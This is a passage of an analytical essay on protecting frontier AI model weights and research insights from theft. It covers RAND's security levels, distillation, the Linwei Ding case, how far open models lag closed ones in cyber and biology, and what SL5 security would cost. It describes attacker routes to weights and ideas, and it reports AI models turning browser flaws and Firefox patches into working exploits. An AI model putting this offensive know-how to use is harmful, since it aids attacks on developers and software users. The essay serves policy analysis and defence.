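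Developers may eventually make distillation harder. The agencies suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them, although The Next Web points out that honest customers who fall under suspicion would also get worse answers. Just Security argues that the companies' technical defences have not been enough, and recommends sanctions and other legal measures. If these measures block distillation, which is easier than stealing weights, theft will become more attractive and developers will need better security.

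### Why ideas are harder to guard

As Aschenbrenner argued, a stolen training method is useful for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who stole the idea before its inventors published it could have made each of their own models much more useful, even though the theft would not have given them a model to run.

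A developer can keep weights on a few servers and off staff laptops, as RAND recommends from SL2 upwards, but it can't restrict ideas this way because researchers need them to do their jobs. An insight may exist in code, design documents, slides and several people's memories, and each of these can leak in a different way. Even very valuable ideas can be easy to leak. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design on which modern language models are built, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

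The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights, but six are new, including approaching former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and getting staff to reveal things in conversation. The experts worried most about spies and talkative employees. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and departing staff. RAND organises the defences into five insight security levels (ISLs), which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights.

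| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments for research, labels on sensitive files, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for AI research |
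| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Encryption that separates compartments, research networks cut off from the internet, limits on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Work only at approved secure sites, vetted staff, nobody working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

As with SL5, RAND claims less for ISL5 than for the levels below it. From ISL3 upwards, the central measure is compartmentalisation, which limits how much any one person can give away. It also hinders research, since people often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

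Each security level for insights assumes suitable protection for the weights and adds to it, but a company can aim for a higher level for one than for the other. RAND describes a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. For the misuse goal this may be sensible, since a terrorist group can't train a frontier model even if it learns how. The exception is techniques that improve a finished model with few resources, which a small group could apply to a model it had downloaded. For the denial goal, the same combination could leave a rival's most useful target poorly protected, because China has the staff and at least some of the chips needed to use new ideas.

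### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding is the former Google engineer whose crude method of copying files Aschenbrenner cited in 2024. He uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

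Even perfect protection for the weights would therefore have made no difference. Ding already had access to the documents through his job, and his lawyers argued that many other Google employees and contractors did too, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. RAND's ISL3 measures, such as systems that stop sensitive files from leaving the network, address this kind of theft. Google could also have done more to check where he was. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his identification card to make it look as though he was in the office.

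Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His company claimed in a document, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's system of ten thousand chips. But he would also have needed thousands of chips, engineers and a lot of money. His lawyers argued at trial that there was no evidence he had commercialised the material. The case shows how easily an insider can take know-how, but it provides little evidence of how much a rival gains from it.

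The Ding case is also weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage than the original verdict suggested. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because, he wrote, the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

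### Chips and the next model

China has roughly a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. It can easily find enough chips to run a stolen model, but training a better one is much harder.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an American developer uses 16 units of computing power to build a model, while its Chinese rival has one. If both grow fivefold in a year, the American developer will have 80 units for the successor and the rival will have five. By then, better methods will have cut the computing power needed to match the first model to a third, or a little over five units. The rival can therefore just about match the old model when the American developer is finishing the new one. On these figures, the shortage of chips puts the rival about a year behind, close to the 13 months that researchers estimate. The agreement may be partly luck, since the growth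 rates describe individual models while the sixteenfold ratio compares whole countries.

Now suppose the rival steals the first model on the day it is finished. The rival's best model would immediately be as good as the leader's, so the first claim in Khanna's warning is largely right. But the rival would still have fewer chips, so it could serve fewer customers and put fewer copies of the model to work. It would also lack the American companies' income. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

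The second claim is much weaker. A year later, the rival still has five units of computing power against 80. Starting from the stolen weights helps, because techniques applied after the main training can improve a model a lot at low cost, and the rival can use the model to write training data for its own. But the American developer can do the same things with its own copy and more chips. If the rival normally trails by six months and learns nothing else from a single theft, it is level at first, three months behind after three months, and six months behind again after six.

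A rival would have to keep stealing models to stay close to the leading developer. A rival that took each new model as soon as it was finished could remain almost level for years without training a frontier model itself. But a developer that finds an intruder after one theft and shuts it out can still keep most of its lead. One theft could be enough to defeat the goal of preventing misuse, however, because a terrorist group might need only one copy.

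A government can also slow the thief after the theft by limiting its access to chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they get the largest share of this computing power by renting time in data centres abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, intending to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. American rules don't forbid such rentals. But enforcement can work. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

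Tighter rules on renting chips might therefore advance the denial goal as much as better protection of the weights would, and they would also slow a rival that relied on distillation or its own research. They would do little to stop a state from using a stolen model as a weapon, because that takes far fewer chips than training the model's successor.

### If the stolen model can do AI research

This reasoning assumes that a thief who steals the weights would still lack the skilled people needed to build the next model. That would be false if the stolen model could do all the work of AI researchers. The thief could then run many copies, have them search for better methods, and use those methods to make up for a shortage of chips. Aschenbrenner has a model of this kind in mind when he fears that a rival could catch up from far behind.

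A rival that stole the weights would still have to divide its chips between running copies of the model and testing the ideas they produce. The leader would have the same model and more chips, so it should make faster progress. Suppose the model lets the leader make ten months of ordinary progress every month, and would let the rival make four if it stole the weights. Without a theft, the rival starts six months behind and continues at the ordinary pace. The table shows where each would be after six months, in months of ordinary progress beyond the leader's starting point. All the numbers are invented.

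| Case | Leader | Rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 60 | 0 | Leader 60 months ahead |
| Theft on the first day | 60 | 24 | Leader 36 months ahead |
| No theft, leader pauses for four months | 20 | 0 | Leader 20 months ahead |
| Theft, leader pauses for four months | 20 | 24 | Rival 4 months ahead |

Even here, if the leader carries on at full speed, the gap reopens and grows to 36 months, compared with 60 without the theft. But if the leader stops for four months to make its systems safe, the theft decides who is ahead. This is the strongest case for the denial goal, because keeping the weights secret would allow the leader to pause without losing its lead. A great power might well mount an OC5 operation for the chance to take that lead.

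The result depends on how much of the speed-up a thief would get from the weights alone. Google recommends only level 3 for models that merely accelerate research, because it expects the speed-up to depend on the tools and working practices around the model. If a thief without those tools and practices could make only two months of progress per month, it would reach 12 in the table, and the leader could pause for four months and still be eight months ahead.

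Google's reservation applies less to a model that fully automates research, and Google recommends level 4 for such a model. The model could probably rebuild many of the missing tools itself, though that would take time and chips. A thief might also steal the tools. RAND counts the software that surrounds a model among the algorithmic insights, and much of that software is on the computers of people who use it every day. A developer that relied on thieves lacking its research tools would have to guard them as carefully as its weights.

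## How long weights must stay protected under each goal

A developer that protects its weights, and perhaps its research tools, has to decide when it can stop. Protection costs money and slows research, and every model eventually becomes too old to be worth stealing. The protection period is the time during which keeping a given set of weights secret still serves a given goal. It starts as soon as the weights exist, which may be months before the public hears about the model.

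### When secrecy stops helping

Under the misuse goal, a model's weights must stay protected until somebody publishes an equally dangerous model, because a terrorist could then download that model instead of stealing the weights. Protection can also end once society's defences are good enough that the model no longer makes a catastrophe much more likely. Under the denial goal, the weights must stay protected until the rival has built an equally capable model or stealing the weights would no longer speed up its work.

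The danger from a model can outlast the period in which its weights must stay protected. If power companies and hospitals have repaired the flaws that the model could exploit, they are fairly safe from it. But if somebody has published an equally capable model, the danger may be greater than before because anyone can get a copy, even though the original developer could reasonably spend less on guarding its own weights.

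One set of weights can also have several protection periods, one for each dangerous ability. An open-weight model may match a closed one at breaking into networks but not at designing pathogens. The closed model's developer then has to keep guarding the weights until all of the model's dangerous abilities are available elsewhere.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated in May that the most capable open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. They used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a lag of three months.

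Scores for single models are imprecise. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, at 151.6 points, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That interval is wider than the gap between open and closed models, although an average over several models should be more reliable.

For cyberattack, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar performance and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. AISI considers this figure weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks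 to test on.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached similar results. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's counterpart to AISI. It found the model about four months behind in cyberattack and six months behind overall. Later estimates cover newer models:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a general lag of 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
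- In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on cyber tests. For the same model, the American standards institute NIST, which houses CAISI, estimated about four months.
- The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares open models with closed ones on a fixed version of a general index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports lags of mostly two to six months in his data, which run to December 2026.

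Any of these figures could be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis partly by the people who run the private WeirdML test, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers trained on public test questions or similar ones, and CAISI's results fit that explanation. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's own unpublished programming test, they scored 42% and 61%.

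As yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a matching score shows how long ago a closed model reached that level, but not how far ahead the closed frontier is now. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 and had the same score on Raschka's index. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368 points and the best open model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 337, so nobody could yet know how long Fable 5.2's protection period would last.

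A developer should therefore plan for longer than the average lag. It should also add the time a model spends in internal use, because these studies measure the lag from public release. If a company uses a model privately for three months and an open-weight model matches it four months after release, the company must protect the weights for seven months.

### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

The assessment of Kimi K3 shows why a single number of months can mislead. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. In the first test, ExploitBench, they gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it could, and it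 scored higher with each stage it reached, from crashing the program to taking control of it. In the second test, The Last Ones, the model had to work through the simulated company network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
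| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not given | 1 in 10 | Up to 7 in 10 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these scores into months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The American models ran without their outer safeguards, so the table shows roughly the cyber ability a thief would get.

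As of July, anyone would soon be able to download a model that sometimes took over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Keeping weights secret was therefore becoming less useful for limiting who had that ability. It was still useful for limiting who could build the most powerful kind of attack from a known browser flaw, which Kimi K3 never managed to do.

That second gap narrowed within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but its figures show its own model only slightly ahead. Other tests found a larger difference. *Chinese AI model carries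 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI's Astra completed nine of ten in a separate set of tests.

For most hacking skills, the misuse period for a closed model has recently lasted roughly four to eight months after release. According to Tom's Hardware, most people can't run the largest open models themselves, and the best open model that fits on a single AI chip scores 23 points below the top. The difficulty of running large models probably doesn't lengthen the misuse period much, because a group that couldn't run Kimi K3 probably couldn't run a stolen frontier model either.

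### Whether biology is different

No comparable public estimate seems to exist for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other subjects. The available evidence is mixed.

On written science questions, the gap is small. CAISI gave models graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and GLM-5.2 answered 91% correctly and Mythos Preview 93%. On a harder science test, the scores were 75% and 83%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 found that the best models had reached the level of PhD experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. If open models were less than a year behind, they probably reached that level in 2025. For written advice about known pathogens, the protection period may therefore already be over.

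Open models may lag further behind in practical laboratory help and the design of new pathogens than in hacking. Developers of closed models block answers to many dangerous biology questions, so other companies can't copy those answers through distillation. Developers of open models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so the finding is weak evidence of how useful they would be to a terrorist.

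For now, a developer can't safely assume that the four-month figure applies to a model that could help a team design a new pathogen. A developer with a private test for that ability could run it on each new open model and end the extra protection only when one matches the developer's own model.

### Using the time to build defences

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. She thinks such a plan would fail and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance.

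Her reason is that although the best model of the day costs more to train each year, matching a given level of capability becomes much cheaper soon after somebody first reaches it. She imagines nuclear weapons that need less and less uranium. Governments could at first watch a few large enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

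Toner would therefore use the interval to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from widely available capabilities, as well as trying to limit their spread. Toner's examples for cyberattacks include training the operators of essential services and building new security tools with the best available models. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving outbreak detection, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these only as illustrations, since she isn't an expert in either field.

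She also describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping new models private for a while, or researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. Weight security helps with the delay, because anyone who steals the weights gets the capability early.

Four to eight months is enough time for some defences but not for others. A software company can repair many flaws in that time if it has access to the closed model that finds them. Vaccines and new systems for detecting outbreaks usually take years to develop. For biology, keeping weights secret therefore mainly postpones the danger, though fewer people can use such a dangerous model until an equally dangerous open one is released.

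Even repairs can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish code changes before the finished update reaches users, and Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that repairs hundreds of flaws during the buffer may have to deliver the updates faster than it does now. Many of its customers will also be slow to install them. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

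Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so quickly that society faces several new threats at once, or someone could find a way to make already public models much better at hacking. Even then, she thinks preparation is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access forever. Her argument applies to fixed levels of ability, such as helping a beginner make smallpox, and she explicitly excludes policies aimed at the leading edge of AI. It therefore supports a limited protection period for the misuse goal but is barely relevant to the denial goal.

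### How long a rival needs to catch up

For the denial goal, the developer has to compare its model with the rival's best one, published or not. The estimates mentioned earlier put China about six and a half or seven months behind. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index shows a steady gap.

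These figures are close to the open-model lags because Chinese companies publish most of their best models. If Beijing stopped them from publishing, the misuse period would get longer, since terrorists would have to wait for someone else to publish an equally capable model. The denial period would stay the same because China would still have its own models.

Weights may also still need protection from a rival state after its own model appears to match them on tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished programming test. A rival in that position could still speed up its work with a stolen Opus model. Old weights may also reveal training methods that the developer still uses.

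By the time a rival state matches one model, the developer will have built another. A terrorist who wants to do something an open model can already do gains nothing from a newer one, but a rival state wants whatever is newest. So although each model needs protection for only six to eight months, the denial goal requires a developer to protect its latest model for as long as it wants to stay ahead. The misuse goal requires this too if each new model adds a dangerous ability that no open model has.

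### How the risk grows with time

The longer weights must stay protected, the more likely they are to be stolen during that time. If thieves succeed at a constant average rate of *h* times a year, the chance of a theft in a very short time *dt* is *h* × *dt*, and the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *h* × *dt*. Multiplying the chances of avoiding theft over *T* years gives exp(−*hT*), so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − exp(−*hT*).

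A rate of 0.2 means one successful theft every five years on average. The three rates in the table are invented.

| Yearly theft rate | 4 months | 7 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 25% | 39% | 63% |

A developer that accepts a 5% chance of theft could tolerate a rate of about 0.15 thefts per year, or one every six and a half years, if the weights must stay protected for four months. If they must stay protected for two years, the rate would have to be about 0.026 per year, or one theft every 39 years. Fairly weak security can therefore be enough when the protection period is short.

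The table understates the benefit, because a thief who steals a model late in the period has less time to use it before it loses its special value. Averaged over all cases, including those with no theft, the thief gets *T* − (1 − exp(−*hT*)) / *h* years of use. At a rate *h* of 0.2, this is about four days for a four-month period and a little over four months for a two-year period. A period six times as long therefore gives the thief about 32 times as much use. This measure is more suitable for a state that wants to get ahead than for a terrorist group, which might need the model for only one attack.

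But a developer that releases a new model every four months has to protect each new one in turn. If it protects six models in a row for four months each, it still has a 33% chance that at least one will be stolen over the two years. The short periods help by reducing the damage from each theft.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. Thieves will try harder once they learn what a model can do. An OC4 operation can take a year and an OC5 operation several years, so an attacker who starts from nothing will probably be too late to steal a model whose secrecy matters for only four months. A state that already has a spy or a hidden way into the network could steal the same model in its first week. For short periods, the formula probably overestimates the danger from newcomers and underestimates the danger from states already inside.

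The formula also treats each month as independent of the last. In practice, an attacker learns from failed attempts, and a defender who catches one may block that method for all attackers. A new flaw in widely used software could raise the rate for a few weeks. Nobody knows *h* for any real company, and a developer can't estimate it by counting past thefts, because thefts may go unnoticed.

### If AI does the research

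A model that automates AI research could lengthen or shorten the denial period. If the leader uses it to pull further ahead, a rival will need longer to build an equal model. But if new models appear every few weeks, each one might soon be too old to be worth stealing.

Whether a stolen model is out of date depends on what the thief would otherwise be using. A model that the leader replaced last month may still be far better than anything the rival has, and would speed up the rival's work. So the time that weights must stay protected gets shorter if the rival progresses faster, but not if the leader does.

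In the earlier example of automated research, the rival starts six months behind, and the leader makes ten months of ordinary progress every month. The table shows how long the rival would need, without theft, to match a model the leader finishes at each of three points. The numbers are invented.

| Rival's progress per month | Model finished at the start | Model finished after 3 months | Model finished after 6 months |
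|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (no automation) | 6 months | 33 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| 10 months (same as the leader) | 18 days | 18 days | 18 days |

If only the leader has automated its research, the protection period grows to years, which makes theft within that period much more likely. At a rate of 0.2 thefts per year, the chance of theft within five years is 63%. If the rival has automated its own research equally well, the period shrinks to a few weeks. In the middle row, the period first becomes shorter than today's and then longer.

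Even the 18-day case might need strong security. A theft would save the rival 18 days of work, in which it would make as much progress as it now makes in six months. A great power could also have arranged access to the network long before. But if the leader loses one model and then finds the intruder, it loses an advantage that would have disappeared within 18 days anyway. In the top row, the rival could use a single stolen copy to speed up its research for years.

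## Whether protection against top intelligence services can be achieved, and at what cost

A leading developer that automates its research before its rivals may have to protect its weights from the most capable states for years. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet provide this level of protection, which it calls SL5. By the end of 2026, no frontier developer had publicly shown that it could.

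### Where developers stand

No frontier developer publishes a security level that outsiders have verified, so any ranking of the companies is partly guesswork. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

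In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated from her own dealings with frontier companies that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 work and some were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND advises against from SL2 upwards. Her estimate is well over a year old, and companies have since hired more security staff, so some have probably reached higher levels.

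Anthropic publishes more about its security than most, but it redacts many details to avoid helping attackers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights. It adds that it can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Other evidence suggests gaps even at SL3, the level meant to stop insiders. Anthropic excluded many insiders from its ASL-3 standard about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, criticised this as lowering the bar at the last minute and pointed out that outsiders don't know what share of employees the exclusion covers. More than a year later, Anthropic's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive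 computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, and nobody took any weights. But since Anthropic needed a tip to discover what its own contractors were doing, it can't be sure it would notice a foreign intelligence service.

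### Why Anthropic stopped promising the highest levels

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic said it had introduced ASL-3 alone and at a reasonable cost, but might find higher levels impossible without collective action. As an example, it quoted RAND's statements that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would "likely require assistance from the national security community".

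Anthropic gave two other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved more slowly on AI safety than the company had hoped. Anthropic chose to stop promising the higher levels rather than define them so that they were easy to meet, which it thought would defeat their purpose.

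RAND's judgement supports only part of this decision. It concerns SL5, but the highest protection Anthropic now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4. Thiergart thinks SL5, unlike SL4 and lower levels, needs coordination between industry and government. Greenblatt notes that ASL-4 security, the next level in Anthropic's old policy, would not have withstood high-effort attacks from states. Anthropic might therefore have been able to keep a promise of ASL-4 security without achieving what RAND considered impossible, though it might have lost ground to competitors that made no such promise.

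The commentator Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now promises to make good safety arguments but also decides which arguments are good. Using external reviewers could partly address this objection, though they could not make the company reach SL4.

### What the SL5 standard requires

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for the protection that RAND had called impossible. The task force is a nonprofit effort whose contributors include security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and former government officials. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls, and added requirements in ten of the catalogue's control families. They group the main measures into five areas.

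| Area | Main requirements | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | No connection to outside networks, extra isolation for systems that hold weights, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave them | Whether encrypted links between distant sites can resist a state |
| Buildings | Rooms built to government rules for classified material, with controlled entrances and shielding against stray signals | Whether a company can credibly certify its own buildings |
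| Chips | Processors that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, and two people for critical operations on the weights | Whether a private company can vet people well enough |
| Supplies | Inspection of hardware, and screening of all outside data before it enters | Whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model |

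Most research would take place on the isolated network but outside the small enclaves that hold the weights. Researchers and AI systems could run experiments there with limited privileges. Code that needed direct access to the weights would first have to pass testing and be cryptographically signed. Anyone moving more data out of an enclave than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted physical media.

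The limit works because weights are so large. Suppose an enclave could send out one gigabyte a day, a figure the draft does not propose. A thief would need almost four years to send out a 1.4-terabyte model, roughly the size of Kimi K3. The model could still answer many questions, because a gigabyte can hold hundreds of millions of words or word fragments.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. Companies could add many software controls later, within the six months that the task force allows for switching on SL5. Thiergart and colleagues expect to add many more controls in later versions, so a company that met every requirement in the first draft would still not reach SL5.

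Some unsettled questions could greatly change the design. If encrypted links between distant sites turn out to be unsafe, a company might be unable to train one model across several data centres. The authors suggest it could perhaps carry updates between sites once a day, but call this speculative.

### Anthropic's trial of isolated systems

Anthropic has begun to test how this kind of isolation would affect its own work. Its archive of safety targets, *Previous goals*, describes a project to imitate the company's main research systems on a very small scale under extreme security. The company planned to finish an inventory of the necessary parts, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by May 2026.

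In May, it postponed the deadline to the end of September so that the same people could work on ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had begun to put controls from its inventory into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the accompanying physical security. Anthropic has not published the productivity loss in its roadmap, although that figure would be more useful to other developers than any current guess.

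Anthropic also built a system that checks whether a model's outputs come from the intended weights. The system would help detect an attacker who had altered or replaced a model, but not one who had copied it.

Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its planned general security improvements by 1 July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force is working to make SL5 available in 2028 or 2029. If both timetables are right, Anthropic will have such a model at least a year before SL5 is available, and the case for the denial goal is strongest during that period.

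### What "state-proof" security would mean

RAND's definition of SL5 gives no figure for how often an attack should fail. A comment on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* offers a more precise definition. It counts security as state-proof if China would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights over two years with an operation that ranked among its top three cyberattacks of the year.

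The commenter thought a company would want this level of security once AI made its research ten times faster, and stronger security soon afterwards. If the AI only did ten times as much work while other bottlenecks held back progress, security this strong might not be the top priority.

The definition still allows a substantial chance of theft. If the risk is constant over time, the definition allows a 3 to 6% chance that the operation succeeds within seven months, 10 to 20% within two years, and 23 to 43% within five years. If two states made independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded within two years would be 19 to 36%. This level of protection may be good enough for a model whose secrecy matters for only a few months, but it is much less reassuring for a model that a rival could use for years to speed up its research.

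Another commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, doubted that anyone could achieve even this. At first jbash took "top priority" to mean a priority for the whole Chinese state, on a level with its own survival. After the other commenter corrected this, jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use for two years against such an operation. The objections were:

- **Missing attacks.** RAND's measures leave out many standard techniques of espionage.
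- **Wrong rules.** Written security levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, but a company can enforce a policy perfectly and still have a bad one.
- **Poor substitutes.** Companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain controls that SL5 needs. They would adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

The last objection is the easiest to compare with what has happened since. Anthropic's plan to run models in isolated environments is some evidence that companies will accept more isolation than jbash expected. However, Anthropic tested isolated computing without much work on the matching physical security, the kind of partial adoption jbash warned about. The SL5 draft also allows its isolated network to span several sites and remote offices, but says it is uncertain whether the links between them can be made safe.

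Neither commenter could cite a test, because nobody has built an SL5 system for frontier AI and then had state-level attackers try to break in for two years. Even if somebody did, one failed attack would not show that the defender would succeed 80 or 90% of the time. The numerical definition lets a company state how much risk it would accept, but no company can currently show that it meets the definition.

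If jbash is right, developers should put more effort into limiting the damage after a theft. This would help most with cyberattacks, where defenders can fix flaws, and least with a model that lets a rival automate its research. Developers could also wait to build such a model until they know how to protect it.

### What the protection would cost

Slower research is probably the largest drawback. Researchers normally try out code on a model and change it within minutes, but the SL5 draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation of information typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown.

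Under the denial goal, slower research reduces the lead that security is meant to protect. If a developer is seven months ahead of a rival that keeps advancing at the developer's original pace, and the rival steals one finished model, the rival catches up. The gap then reopens over the next seven months, as in the earlier example of ordinary research. The table compares one such theft with a permanent slowdown that prevents all thefts, using invented figures for the slowdown.

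| Case | Average lead over two years | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown and no theft | 7 months | 7 months |
| No slowdown, one theft | About 6 months | 7 months |
| 10% slowdown, no theft | 5.8 months | 4.6 months |
| 30% slowdown, no theft | 3.4 months | None |

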